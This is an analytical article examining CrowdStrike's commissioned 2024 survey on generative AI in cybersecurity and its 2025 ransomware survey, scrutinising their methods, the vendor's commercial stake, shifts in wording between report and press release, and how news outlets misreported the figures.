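# CrowdStrike's surveys on AI in cybersecurity and AI-driven ransomware

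## What are the two surveys, and how were they carried out?

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity company whose software detects and blocks intrusions into its customers' computer systems. It commissioned two surveys that writers on AI and security often cite. The *State of AI in Cybersecurity Survey*, published in December 2024, covers what just over 1,000 security professionals want from generative AI, which produces text and other content on request. For the *State of Ransomware Survey*, published in October 2025, 1,100 IT and security decision-makers answered questions about ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment) and about attackers' use of AI. A company that commissions a survey pays for the research, usually helps to shape the questions, and publishes the results itself.

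CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, a platform, which in the security industry means one vendor's integrated set of security products. A product for a single task is called a point solution. Falcon covers endpoints (laptops, servers and other machines), cloud workloads, user identities and data. It relies on a small program on each machine and on telemetry, the data that a security company's software records on its customers' systems. CrowdStrike also sells Charlotte AI, a generative AI (GenAI) security tool. Such tools, often chat assistants, use a language model to help security staff detect, investigate and respond to attacks.

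The company therefore has a commercial stake in both sets of answers. A security team that wants GenAI inside a platform, from a security specialist, wants something much like Charlotte AI. In CrowdStrike's *Eighty Percent of Security Leaders Prefer Platform-Based GenAI* (2024), the press release for the first survey, chief technology officer Elia Zaitsev moves from the findings to Charlotte AI within one quotation. CrowdStrike's *80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Prefer Platform-Delivered GenAI for Stronger Defense* (2024), a blog post from the same day, ends by promoting Charlotte AI and several other products and offering a free trial. The ransomware report closes with advice to integrate AI-powered detection across endpoints, identity and cloud, which Falcon covers, and the press release on CrowdStrike's investor site ends by promoting the company's own AI agents. Such promotion is usual in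 vendor research. The stake matters most for choices that readers cannot see, such as which questions CrowdStrike asked and which answers it left out of the report.

### The 2024 survey and ViB

CrowdStrike published the GenAI survey on 17 December 2024, about five months after the interviews ended. The report is also a way to collect contacts. Government Executive Media Group offers it free to registered members and warns them that it may share their details with content sponsors. A Chinese document library carries English text from the report as CrowdStrike's *网络安全领域AI状况调研* (2025) and *人工智能在网络安全领域的现状调查* (2025).

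CrowdStrike describes its method in one paragraph. It worked with the research firm ViB to survey 1,022 cybersecurity and IT professionals around the world in June and July 2024. The 31 questions covered attitudes to GenAI security tools, worries about them, what drives a purchase, how buyers decide, and how far each respondent had got towards buying. CrowdStrike analysed the answers itself. In a footnote on its web page for the survey, it acknowledges that it commissioned the work.

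Crouse (2024) reported in *CrowdStrike Survey Highlights Security Challenges in AI Adoption*, an article for the news site TechRepublic, that respondents came from the US, the Asia-Pacific region, EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and elsewhere. CrowdStrike charts them by region and by industry, and the industries include insurance, manufacturing, state and local government, and colleges. Their seniority is less clear, because CrowdStrike calls them "professionals" in the method paragraph, "leaders and practitioners" in the report's introduction, and "security leaders" in the press release's headline.

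CrowdStrike's report defines GenAI in cybersecurity as systems that create new content by learning from large datasets, and its examples include automated incident response plans and simulated phishing emails. It defines a platform-based approach as one that joins multiple tools, data and processes in a unified system, and the next sentence promotes the benefits of getting GenAI as part of a platform. CrowdStrike wrote these passages for the report's readers, and it is unclear from the method paragraph whether respondents saw the same wording before they chose between a platform and a point solution.

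On 19 July 2024, during the two months of fieldwork, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. *Code Red* (2024), by Vanson Bourne, the research firm that later carried out the ransomware survey, describes the damage to CrowdStrike's brand among IT decision-makers in the UK. CrowdStrike gives only the months of its own survey, so outsiders cannot tell how many people answered after the outage. That number would be useful because some of the questions were about switching vendors.

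ViB does more than research. In HubSpot's directory of marketing companies, it calls itself a "B2B demand generation partner", which means that it finds business customers for technology sellers. It lists market research among its services, along with email marketing, webinars and appointment setting. The software review site G2 lists ViB under lead generation in *ViB.Tech Reviews*. ViB also courts security vendors, offering them "qualified leads from our buying community" in the notice for a marketers' dinner that it sponsored, the Cybersecurity Marketing Society's *CyberMarketing Leaders Dinner @ Gartner SRM, Sponsored by ViB*.

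That community is made up of technology workers who have signed up to hear about new products. Members tell ViB their role and interests. They can download material, watch webinars, take surveys and meet vendors one to one, and a rewards program pays them for their time and expertise. On an older version of the member portal, ViB said that its programs introduce products to members "while providing quality leads to our partners", and that members' survey participation helps determine which programs it recommends to them. The members ViB promotes are active buyers. One success story features Philippe Bourdon, who heads IT and security at the services company Mastech Digital. He had bought four products through the community and said he made one purchase for every eight to ten meetings.

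ViB has also sold a service, Deal Discovery, that uses surveys to find sales leads for its clients (ViB, 2023). A client describes the buyers it is looking for, and ViB invites matching community members to take part in research on their buying priorities. Subject experts screen out people with no involvement in the technology. ViB then compiles a list of leads from the remaining answers, with each person's budget, buying timeline and rival vendors under consideration. The people on the list agree to let the client contact them. The announcement does not mention CrowdStrike, so it does not show that the 1,022 respondents became sales leads. But CrowdStrike's questions about purchase drivers and buying journeys are similar to those used in Deal Discovery.

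This is almost certainly the ViB that CrowdStrike hired, since its name, business and clients match, although CrowdStrike gives only the name "ViB". The method paragraph also omits how respondents were recruited. They probably came from the ViB Community, which would mean the sample was drawn from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, rather than at random from a population. Offering rewards can lead people to abuse such panels. In a five-star G2 review from March 2026, one client wished ViB would do more about people who misuse the community to collect rewards. That is a single review from well after the survey, so it is weak evidence about these respondents.

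### The 2025 survey and Vanson Bourne

CrowdStrike commissioned the ransomware survey from Vanson Bourne, a research firm that specialises in technology markets. The two companies had worked together for years. CrowdStrike's *2,200 IT decision-makers from around the world answer the pressing questions* (2021) describes that year's survey as the fourth annual one from Vanson Bourne. Its listed themes include a slow loss of trust in older suppliers "including Microsoft", which competes with CrowdStrike in security software.

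Vanson Bourne and CrowdStrike ran the ransomware survey from 19 June to 17 July 2025. Of the 1,100 respondents, 600 were in the United States, 100 each in the United Kingdom and Australia, and 75 each in France, Germany, India and Singapore. (One chart in the report has a bar for "Australia & New Zealand", but the method appendix lists only Australia.) Every respondent worked for a public or private sector organisation with at least 250 employees.

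Respondents assessed their own expertise, and to qualify they had to claim either a deep understanding of their organisation's security systems, policies, tools and strategies, or familiarity with the key tools and policies and a solid overall understanding. CrowdStrike calls them "senior IT and cybersecurity decision-makers" in the report's appendix and "global security leaders" on the report's web page, but the report gives separate figures for mid-level managers and, in one place, for "junior management".

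Vanson Bourne's method for finding the respondents is not public. The firm has its own opt-in panel, which Vanson Bourne's *VB Community* describes as a network of IT and business decision-makers who go through several verification steps. CrowdStrike does not say in the report whether the respondents came from this panel.

The survey's purpose is better documented than its recruitment, because Vanson Bourne advertises the project as a case study. According to Vanson Bourne's *2025 State of Ransomware Survey* (2025), CrowdStrike wanted the findings to be "a central component" of its marketing communications strategy for the first half of 2025. They were to support a "thought leadership" campaign that would build CrowdStrike's reputation and demonstrate its expertise in ransomware. Vanson Bourne ran the survey and turned the results into a narrative presentation to help CrowdStrike focus on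 the main storylines. CrowdStrike wrote its report from that material, and Vanson Bourne lists support for "commercial momentum" among the outcomes.

Vanson Bourne's description of the research resembles CrowdStrike's headline conclusion, which was that organisations overestimate their readiness for ransomware. It gives the topic as the industrialisation of ransomware and "the ransomware readiness gap", and the aim as understanding any gaps between how ready organisations think they are and how ready they are. Vanson Bourne wrote the case study afterwards, so it may have fitted the description to the result. A company can also set out to measure a gap and honestly find one. Still, the case study describes a project that started from a marketing campaign.

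CrowdStrike published the report on 21 October 2025 and announced it in a press release with the title *76 Percent of Organizations Struggle to Match the Speed of AI-Powered Attacks* (2025). The report uses "AI-powered" and similar phrases throughout without defining them. "AI-powered attack" most plainly means an attack in which the attacker used AI at some stage, but a respondent could have had something much narrower or much vaguer in mind.

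The report combines the survey results with observations from CrowdStrike's own threat researchers, for which it cites a separate CrowdStrike report. One example is that criminal groups encrypt a victim's files remotely from a machine the victim does not manage. The report also quotes two remarks by unnamed respondents, one regretting budget cuts and the other that security investment had not kept pace with growing threats. Both carry the same attribution, to a board member or top executive at an Australian financial services firm. Vanson Bourne lists the project's method only as quantitative, so it is unclear whether the remarks come from an open question in the survey or from elsewhere.

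One of CrowdStrike's download pages for the ransomware report could mislead readers about how the survey was done. In April 2026 the page still ended with a footnote about a different survey, of 291 small-business professionals in the US, carried out in February and March 2025. Their organisations had between 1 and 249 employees, so none of them could have qualified for the ransomware survey. A second download page for the same report had no such footnote in June 2026.

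### What CrowdStrike disclosed

The table compares the method paragraph of the 2024 report with the whole of the 2025 report. A "base" is the group of respondents from which a percentage is calculated, such as all respondents or only those who paid a ransom.

| | GenAI survey, 2024 | Ransomware survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research firm | ViB | Vanson Bourne |
| Fieldwork | June and July 2024 | 19 June to 17 July 2025 |
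| Sample | 1,022, with charts by region and industry | 1,100, with a number for each country but none for each sector |
| Questions | 31, by topic only | No total and no questionnaire |
| Recruitment | Not in the method paragraph | Absent |
| Response rate | Not in the method paragraph | Absent |
| Weighting | Not in the method paragraph | Absent |
| Size of each base | Not in the method paragraph | Absent for subgroups such as victims who paid |
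| Full data tables | Not in the method paragraph | Absent |

Judging by the published figures, CrowdStrike appears not to have weighted the answers to its ransomware survey, meaning it did not adjust them so that each group counted in proportion to its real size. For each country, it reports the share of victims who had believed, before their latest attack, that they were very well prepared. The shares range from 32% in France to 58% in Singapore. Their average is 49.8% if each country counts in proportion to its sample, which matches the published total of 50%, and 48.4% if every country counts equally. This check is rough because the number of victims in each country is unknown. If the answers were unweighted, American answers make up more than half of the report's worldwide figures.

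In both method statements, CrowdStrike gives only the size of the final sample. Other publishers of security surveys disclose somewhat more. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports 873 responses from 99 countries, of which 804 remained after eight demographic questions screened out unqualified respondents. These figures do not give a response rate either, because they leave out the people who never replied, but they do show how many responses the screening removed.

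## What did security professionals say they want from generative AI?

In CrowdStrike's survey of security professionals in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents preferred to get GenAI through a security platform rather than a point solution, and 76% preferred tools built for cybersecurity to general-purpose ones. But very few had bought any GenAI security tool.

Both figures show which of two kinds of product respondents prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or what they would pay for it. A team that prefers integrated tools, and so counts towards the 80%, might still buy a separate one that worked better.

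### How close were they to buying?

CrowdStrike reports that 64% of respondents were researching GenAI tools or had already bought one. Most of them were still researching or testing. In Techzine's *Security teams want to adopt GenAI, but aren’t doing it yet*, the 64% breaks down into 6% who had bought or deployed a tool, 11% who had chosen one, 18% who were testing and 29% at an earlier stage of research. Another 32% were only learning about the tools. (The same article puts 77% of respondents in North America and describes 61% as managers or practitioners.)

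Crouse describes the 6% as "actively using" GenAI tools. That may overstate their use, since the category also covers tools that a company had bought but not yet used. But CrowdStrike asked about purchases, so the 6% probably leaves out analysts who used a general chatbot at work without buying anything.

Of the respondents who had started their "buying journeys", 69% intended to buy within 12 months. CrowdStrike's report doesn't define this group, but its blog post says that 64% of respondents had "kicked off their GenAI purchase journey", so the base is probably the same 64%. If so, about 44% of all respondents (0.64 × 0.69) intended to buy within 12 months. Several news outlets mistakenly applied this figure to all respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI* says 70% of respondents intended to buy, CIO Dive says "around 70%", and ITPro's *What do security pros want from generative AI?*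 says 68%. The largest error is in Techopedia's *What 1,000 Global Cybersecurity Leaders Think of GenAI in 2025*, which says the whole 64% "have already purchased one", more than ten times the real share.

These findings date from mid-2024, and use has almost certainly grown a lot since. ISC2 (2025), a professional body, surveyed 436 cybersecurity professionals, and 30% said their teams had already integrated AI security tools. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36% have built them into a defined workflow in their security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors for and responds to attacks. Most of the others use AI individually, without rules or consistent checking.

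The three surveys do not show a trend. CrowdStrike asked about buying GenAI tools, whereas the SANS question covers machine learning in general, which security products used long before chatbots. The SANS survey also has sponsors and a smaller sample, which the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, puts at 444. On its web page for the survey, the institute reports "79% of respondents" as "79% of SOCs", although one analyst may use AI when the rest of the team does not. Still, even the stricter 36% is six times CrowdStrike's 6%. Crowley's headline figures do not separate AI inside a platform from standalone tools, so they cannot be used to test the 80%.

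### Priorities and worries

Respondents' main reason for considering GenAI was to improve how they detect and respond to attacks. Operational efficiency came second and coping with skills shortages third. In a vendor, they looked first for proven leadership in cybersecurity, then for incident response expertise and in-house threat intelligence (research on attackers and their methods). According to CrowdStrike, these mattered more than a vendor's investment in AI research or its partnerships with large language model makers. These preferences favor CrowdStrike, which sells incident response and threat intelligence, but they are also what one would expect from people who work in security.

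In Techopedia's list of the tasks respondents most wanted GenAI to do, analysing and summarising threat intelligence came first, followed by help investigating detections, then automated responses. Writing queries and scripts ranked sixth of seven, and helping new analysts learn the job ranked last, even though CrowdStrike promotes faster onboarding as one of GenAI's benefits.

CrowdStrike also says that respondents "overwhelmingly" believe GenAI will improve analysts' work rather than replace them, but it gives no figure for this in the report's list of takeaways or in the press release. The blog post predicts that GenAI will leave behind only the analysts who refuse to use it, which a 2024 opinion survey could not establish.

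Another widely repeated figure is that 83% would not trust tools that give "unsuitable or ill-advised security guidance". It is hard to see why anyone would trust such tools. The result also does not show whether general-purpose tools give worse guidance than specialised ones, so it does not support the 76% figure. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless presents fear of bad guidance as the main reason respondents favoured specialised tools.

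Respondents' main economic concern was measuring the return on GenAI spending, followed by the cost of licences and then unpredictable or confusing pricing. In the blog post, CrowdStrike sums this up as "Price Is Secondary to Results", although two of the top three concerns are about price. Infosecurity Magazine reported that most security leaders believe the return outweighs the cost, but respondents had actually said they found the return hard to quantify.

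CrowdStrike then ranked four kinds of return by importance. Crouse gives the shares:

- 31% for savings from platform consolidation and more efficient use of security tools
- 30% for fewer security incidents
- 26% for less time spent managing tools
- 13% for shorter and cheaper training

The top answer combines two savings. A company could use its tools more efficiently without moving to a platform, so it is unclear how many of the 31% had platforms in mind. The top answer's lead over fewer incidents is only one percentage point, or about ten people.

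Respondents were split on whether GenAI is worth the risk. TechRadar's *Safety policies are needed for safe AI adoption, security leaders say* reports that 39% thought the rewards outweighed the risks, 40% thought the two comparable, and 21% thought the risks were greater. Its summary says that the benefits "don't yet outweigh the risks for most", which is consistent with the 61% who were not convinced of a net benefit. Further down, it asks whether the risks outweigh the rewards and answers "Not really", which is consistent with optimists outnumbering pessimists by nearly two to one.

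The top safety concern was that sensitive data would leak to the language models behind the tools. Attacks on the tools came next, followed by a lack of guardrails, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and too little public regulation. Some 87% said their organisations had introduced new security policies for GenAI or would develop them within the next year. In its press release, CrowdStrike rounds this up to "nearly 90%" who are "proactively establishing" guidelines, but doesn't mention that some of these policies were only planned.

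The split on risk and the 6% are among the more believable results in the survey, because a company that sells GenAI has little to gain from either. CrowdStrike deserves some credit for including them, but it did not publicize them much. The press release omits the three-way split, and the blog post gives only the 21%. Respondents' worries were also somewhat useful to CrowdStrike's business, since it promotes data protection and a service for testing AI systems in the same press release.

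### How the wording changed

CrowdStrike described the same survey answers differently in the report, in the press release and on the web page where readers can download the report.

| Finding | Report | Press release | Landing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (80%) | "prefer" GenAI through a platform | "Platform or Nothing", followed by "prefer" | "only want GenAI if it's part of a platform"; lower down, "preferred" |
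| Built for security (76%) | "prefer" | "demand", "rejecting general-purpose tools" | "prefer", "rejecting generic, one-size-fits-all solutions" |
| Changing tools or vendor (63%) | "would consider overhauling" tools; in a graphic, "would change security vendors" | "would overhaul their current security stack" | GenAI "could be the deciding factor" in buying a platform |
| Integration (ranked first) | Integration "with existing security tools" | "integration" | "platform integration" |
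| Breaches (74%) | Had a breach in the previous 12 to 18 months, or worried about one | "a breach in the last year" or "concerns about vulnerabilities" | Absent |

The most serious change is to the 80% figure. "Only want GenAI if it's part of a platform" means that four in five security teams would turn down a standalone tool, which doesn't follow from a stated preference. CrowdStrike uses the softer "preferred" further down the same landing page. On another download page, CrowdStrike still had the stronger claim next to promotional material from 2026.

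In the press release, CrowdStrike's Elia Zaitsev says that organisations are "no longer interested in piecemeal solutions", and CrowdStrike reads the 63% as a sign of "a decisive shift" towards platforms. CrowdStrike gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the 63% alone can't show a shift.

The press release also changes "would consider overhauling" to "would overhaul". The graphic in CrowdStrike's own report already omits "consider" and uses the wording "would change security vendors". Changing vendors is different from overhauling tools, since a company can do either without the other. Without the questionnaire, outsiders cannot tell which of these respondents agreed to, or whether the 63% includes people who answered "maybe", so the version with "consider" is safer to quote.

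The integration finding changed less noticeably. Respondents gave top priority to how well GenAI works with the security tools they already have. On the landing page, this becomes a request for "platform integration", which sounds like a request for a product such as Falcon. A standalone assistant that connects to many vendors' tools could satisfy the original request just as well, and might be better for a team that uses several vendors. The original finding is also somewhat at odds with the 63%, since replacing existing tools is different from integrating GenAI with them.

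The 74% figure is of little use in any version. It combines respondents whose organisations had a breach in the previous 12 to 18 months with respondents who were worried that they might be vulnerable to one, so it does not show how many had a breach or how many were worried. The press release shortens the period to "the last year", which would normally lower the number of breaches, but keeps the 74%.

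### How the press used the survey

CrowdStrike emphasized the demand for platforms, but several journalists led with other findings. Crouse opened her TechRepublic article by reporting that "just 39%" of respondents said the rewards outweigh the risks. TechRadar's headline was about the need for safety policies, and Techzine's was about how few teams had adopted the tools. The press release contains neither the 39% nor the 6% figure, so these writers must have used other sources.

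Crouse also put the share of respondents who thought the risks were greater at 26%, while CrowdStrike's blog post and TechRadar put it at 21%. The 21% is almost certainly right, because adding it to the other two shares, 39% and 40%, gives 100%, while using 26% gives 105%. Infosecurity Magazine printed the same three figures as Crouse. Two outlets are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so it may come from an early copy of CrowdStrike's material, or one article may have borrowed from the other.

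Other outlets stay close to the press release. SecurityBrief UK's *CrowdStrike survey reveals shift to GenAI in cybersecurity* repeats the "shift", the 74% and Zaitsev's praise of Charlotte AI. CRN Asia's *Security leaders prefer platform-based GenAI tools* adds some passages from the full report and the question of whether the matter is "as simple as it looks", then ends with CrowdStrike's product description almost word for word. Hollingworth (2025), in *AI is not just a tool, it’s a target*, also quotes Zaitsev at length, but puts the 39% in the same sentence as the 80%, so readers see enthusiasm and doubt together.

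Only three of the articles included much material from outside CrowdStrike. ITPro cited a study's warning that security staff could lose vital skills if they rely on AI too heavily, and quoted a security professional who thought that "sprinkling generative AI" across a company's systems could add complexity and distract defenders. CIO Dive cited surveys by the training company Skillsoft and the data security company Cohesity, and also interviewed Zaitsev, who is not an independent source on the subject. Techopedia quoted people at other technology companies, including two at Palo Alto Networks, a CrowdStrike competitor that also sells security platforms. None of this material tests whether buyers prefer platforms.

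None of these outlets plainly told readers that CrowdStrike stood to gain from the answers, though The Digital Insider's *CrowdStrike* began by saying that the company commissioned the survey. SecurityBrief UK and CRN Asia mentioned Charlotte AI as an example of what respondents wanted, not as a reason for caution. Techzine came closest, remarking dryly that respondents' liking for platforms was "just as well", because security vendors were moving to them "en masse".

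## What did the ransomware survey find about AI-powered attacks?

Most respondents to CrowdStrike's summer 2025 ransomware survey said that attackers' use of AI was making it harder to prepare for ransomware. CrowdStrike published many of their opinions about AI but did not say how many of the ransomware attacks on their organisations had involved it.

The most widely repeated result is that 76% of organisations "struggle to match the speed and sophistication of AI-powered attacks", as CrowdStrike put it in the press release. In the report, 76% agree that preparing is increasingly difficult as attackers use AI to adapt and evade defences. That is a weaker claim, since preparation can get harder for an organisation that still stops every attack. On a separate item about speed, only 45% worried that they couldn't detect and respond to threats as quickly as AI-automated attacks can execute.

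CrowdStrike describes this 45% as "nearly half" in the report and "nearly 50%" in the press release. *93% of Ransomware Victims Lose Data*, Quinn's article for the technology site DIGIT, rounds it up to "half".

### What respondents said about AI

CrowdStrike probably asked respondents how strongly they agreed with the statement behind the 76% figure, since Hipolito (2025), in *Australia & New Zealand lag in rapid ransomware recovery rates*, reports that 49% of respondents in the region "strongly agreed" with a different item about AI. The article quotes the 76% statement as "it's increasingly difficult to be fully prepared". CrowdStrike's report gives only the totals, so readers can't tell how many of the 76% agreed strongly.

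The description of the 48% figure changed more between the report and the press release. In the report, 48% named "faster and more automated attack chains" as the greatest threat from ransomware. An attack chain is the series of steps from first break-in to ransom demand. The passage is about ransomware as a business and doesn't mention AI. In the press release, the same 48% cite "AI-automated attack chains". The two phrases mean different things, because criminals automated parts of their attacks long before generative AI. The press release may be closer to the wording of the questionnaire, which is unpublished.

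"Greatest" may also be too strong. CrowdStrike reports that, on average worldwide, 45% of respondents were concerned about AI-enabled threats and 40% about malware made with GenAI. If these answers came from the same list as the 48%, respondents must have been able to pick more than one, so the 48% chose automation as one of several top threats.

The result closest to direct experience is that 84% of respondents had seen a "measurable increase" in phishing or credential theft that they suspected was AI-assisted. Security teams can count phishing emails, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a well-written one, so AI's part in the increase is a guess even though the increase itself may be well measured. The figure also covers phishing and credential theft in general, most of which never leads to ransomware. CrowdStrike left this figure out of the press release.

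Most of the other AI results are opinions or predictions:

- 87% consider AI-generated social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) more convincing than traditional methods.
- 82% believe GenAI makes phishing emails harder to identify, even for well-trained employees.
- 87% expect deepfake audio and video to become major attack vectors in future ransomware campaigns.
- 85% believe traditional detection methods are becoming obsolete against AI-enhanced attacks.

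The first two deserve some weight because IT staff see a lot of phishing, but the last two provide little evidence of what attackers were doing in 2025. Respondents also judged their own defences against phishing generously. Although 92% believed their employees were well trained to spot it, 45% of victims said it was how the attackers got in.

The 89% figure for support of AI-powered protection is the most useful for selling AI products and the least documented. According to the press release, 89% of respondents view such protection as "essential to closing the gap", but this result does not seem to be in the report, where the only 89% is the share of healthcare respondents who expect deepfakes to become a major threat. CrowdStrike's blog post about the survey, *Ransomware Reality*, says the 89% view AI-powered protection as "the solution", which is a stronger claim because something can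 be essential without being enough. Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2025) describes 89% as "counting on" AI, although only 53% of respondents said they used AI-powered threat detection.

### Were organisations overconfident?

CrowdStrike bases its claim of overconfidence, which it calls "the confidence illusion", on three percentages. Of the 1,100 respondents, 78% (about 858) reported an attack within the past year. Half of those (about 429) said they had believed beforehand that they were very well prepared, and 22% of that half (about 94) recovered within 24 hours.

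CrowdStrike often reports these percentages with the wrong base. In the blog post, it says that half of "the 1,100 global security leaders surveyed" had believed they were very well prepared, which would be 550 people instead of 429. It also applies the 22% to all the organisations that had suffered an attack, which would make about 189 fast recoveries instead of 94. On a download page, CrowdStrike writes that "half of organizations feel" very prepared, although respondents were describing how they had felt before their latest attack. Security Boulevard used an even broader base, reporting that 22% of all respondents said their organisation "can recover" within 24 hours. The report's own web page has the correct base.

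Even with the right base, the 22% alone doesn't show that confidence was an illusion. Readers would also need the recovery rate among the other 429 victims, who had been less confident. If only 5% of them recovered within a day, the confident organisations were better prepared. CrowdStrike must have that rate, but the report doesn't include it.

The country figures allow a rough estimate of whether confidence matched readiness. The share that recovered within 24 hours was 35% in the UK, 25% in Germany, 23% in France, 17% in the US and 7% in Singapore. Hipolito adds 9% for Australia and New Zealand and says India did better than that. If India falls between 9% and the US figure of 17%, the average across the sample is about 18%. CrowdStrike doesn't clearly state the base for these figures, but if they cover all victims, about 14% of the less confident victims recovered within a day, compared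 with 22% of the confident ones. Confidence would then have been a weak sign of readiness, though a different base would change the estimate.

A respondent could also feel very well prepared without expecting to recover in a day, perhaps because restoring systems without paying, or keeping essential services running, seemed good enough. One regional result avoids this problem because it concerns the 24-hour target. Hipolito reports that 86% of respondents in Australia and New Zealand were confident they could recover within 24 hours, while 9% had done so. This is better evidence of overconfidence than anything in the worldwide report, but 9% of the region's victims is only about seven organisations. Cyber Daily's *Australian businesses are overconfident when it comes to ransomware preparedness* describes the 86% as what organisations "expect", so respondents may have been thinking of their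 defences after improvements made since the attack.

CrowdStrike is also unclear about how much damage the attacks did. In the report's summary, "nearly 25%" suffered significant disruption or data loss. In a graphic two pages later, 42% of the confident victims suffered significant downtime. The two figures may come from different questions or cover different groups of respondents. The press release includes only the lower figure.

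CrowdStrike also argues that just 38% of victims fixed the problem that had let the attackers in, which the blog post takes as a sign of "a lack of urgency". But the 38% comes from a chart headed "Reasons for improved confidence since last attack", alongside more investment (51%), better monitoring (47%) and better training (45%). Respondents seem to have been choosing reasons for feeling more confident, so someone who had fixed the problem but felt more confident for other reasons might not have ticked it. The other 62% didn't necessarily leave the problem unfixed.

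### The gap between leaders and security teams

The press release also has a second 76%: the share who report a disconnect between their leaders' view of ransomware readiness and actual preparedness. This is a separate item from the one about AI. (The report has a third 76%, for respondents concerned about stopping ransomware that spreads from an unmanaged machine over Windows file sharing.)

CrowdStrike describes the disconnect as one between leadership and the security team in the report's text, but as one between leadership and reality in the graphic beside it. These are different claims, because a security team could disagree with its leaders and be wrong.

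To support the finding, CrowdStrike says 54% of board members and top executives thought their organisations were very prepared, compared with 46% of "security teams". The chart labels the second group "mid-level management" and omits senior managers, whom CrowdStrike reports separately elsewhere. Since every respondent was an IT or security decision-maker, some of the top executives may well have been heads of security. The two groups also did not necessarily work for the same organisations, so the eight-point difference can't show how often leaders and staff disagree within the same organisation.

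### Does paying a ransom make things worse?

CrowdStrike found that 83% of victims who paid a ransom were attacked again, by the same attackers or different ones. The company says in its report that this shows payment "marks organizations as profitable targets". Its press release has the heading "Paying Ransom Fuels Repeat Attacks".

CrowdStrike reports that 83% of organisations that paid a ransom were attacked again, but it doesn't give the share for those that didn't pay. Without that comparison, the survey can't show that paying leads to more attacks. Attacks were common across the sample, with 78% of all respondents reporting one within a single year. Organisations that pay may also differ from those that don't. Weak defences and poor backups, for example, could lead an organisation both to pay and to suffer a second attack.

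Other surveys suggest that repeat attacks are common among victims in general. Insurance Journal's *Survey* (2024) reports a poll by the security company Semperis, in which 74% of the organisations attacked in the past 12 months had suffered several attacks. Most of the victims in that poll had paid, so it can't isolate the effect of payment either. A survey by another security company, Cybereason, comes a little closer to doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *78% of Organizations Suffer Repeat Ransomware Attacks After Paying* reports that 78% of payers suffered a second breach, while 56% of all organisations had more than one ransomware attack in 24 months. That gap is consistent with CrowdStrike's claim, but the 56% is a share of a group that includes both payers and non-payers, and possibly organisations that weren't attacked at all.

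CrowdStrike probably had enough non-payers to compare them properly with payers. It reports that 45% of payers could not recover all their data, and that 21% of the confident victims had paid and still could not recover everything. If the 45% rate also holds among the confident victims, about 47% of them paid (0.21 ÷ 0.45) and more than 200 did not.

CrowdStrike also claims that 93% of victims who paid had their data stolen "anyway". In the report's chart, the 93% "know or suspect" that attackers copied data out of their systems, so the figure includes suspected thefts. The word "anyway" is also misleading. Attackers who steal data normally do so before they demand a ransom, so paying could not have prevented the theft. Victims who pay hope to get a way to restore their files, a promise not to publish the stolen data, or both.

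A more useful test of payment would be whether the attackers kept that promise. CrowdStrike reports that 24% of victims had stolen data publicly released or sold, but doesn't separate those who paid from those who didn't. If the rate were much lower among those who paid, paying would have helped them. The gap between 93% and 24% is consistent with that, although criminals may also publish or sell data later, or without the victim's knowledge.

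CrowdStrike and its research firm, Vanson Bourne, made the claim stronger as they repeated it. On a page that still promoted the survey in December 2026, CrowdStrike says that 93% "lost data regardless of payment". Vanson Bourne extends the figure to all organisations, "regardless of whether or not they paid the ransom". Readers could easily take "lost" to mean that 93% never got their data back, but 45% of payers could not recover all of it. Hipolito and Cyber Daily both kept "suspect" or "suspected".

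### Comparisons missing from the report

The largest gap is that the survey gives no figure for AI use in the victims' own attacks. Later surveys have covered this. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports that 65% of victims in a survey by the security company Proofpoint said AI had made the attack on them more effective. Victims can be wrong about that, but they were describing a particular attack, while most of CrowdStrike's AI questions were about attacks in general.

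CrowdStrike also had the data to check whether defensive AI helped. Besides the 53% with AI-powered detection, 51% used automated incident response and 48% AI-enhanced phishing detection. The report has no comparison of recovery times between organisations with and without these tools, though it recommends AI-powered detection. For three sectors, CrowdStrike gives both AI use and recovery:

| Sector | Use AI-powered threat detection | Recovered within 24 hours, among victims who had felt very well prepared |
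|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 54% | 23% |
| Financial services | 50% | 38% |
| Public sector | 41% | 12% |

The public sector used AI the least and recovered the least often, which fits the idea that AI helps. But healthcare used slightly more AI than financial services and recovered much less often. Three sectors are too few to show whether AI helps, especially when they differ so much in money, staff and age of equipment.

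CrowdStrike says that organisations with older antivirus software when attacked were more likely to suffer significant impact than those without it. Organisations with endpoint detection and response (software that watches machines for suspicious behaviour), its equivalent for user identities, or threat intelligence were more likely to report minimal impact. CrowdStrike, which sells all three, gives no percentages for these comparisons, so the differences could be large or trivial. Organisations that still run old antivirus software may also have smaller security budgets and fewer staff, either of which could explain a worse outcome.

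### How the press covered it

Many outlets reprinted the press release. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, ran it nearly word for word, including CrowdStrike's product description and free trial link. *CrowdStrike survey finds 76% of organisations struggle to match the speed*, in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO, used much of the same text. The website of AM 590 The Answer, a US radio station, also carried the release.

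Some outlets strengthened the 76% claim further. Techitup Middle East's *CrowdStrike Survey* carried the release under a headline saying that 76% "Can't Keep Up with AI Attacks", and CRN India wrote that 76% are "unable to match" them. An organisation that struggles to keep up may still succeed, and respondents had agreed only that preparing was getting harder. Tech Edition's *Most organisations struggle to keep pace with AI-powered ransomware, says CrowdStrike survey* changed AI-powered attacks to "AI-powered ransomware attacks", which suggests that the ransomware itself uses AI. Security Boulevard dropped AI from the claim, reporting that 76% struggle with attacks that have grown in volume and sophistication.

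Quinn made the most serious error by writing in the DIGIT article, after describing the AI findings, that "this has led to a spike in critical incidents" and citing the 78% who had suffered an attack. The survey did not measure what caused those attacks. The article also gives no figure for an earlier year, so the 78% can't show a spike. Quinn also cited outside evidence from Microsoft, but it was about data theft rather than AI.

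Insurance News' *Ransom payers marked as ‘profitable targets’* puts CrowdStrike's explanation for the repeat attacks in its headline. The article attributes the quoted phrase to CrowdStrike but does not address how often non-payers were attacked again.

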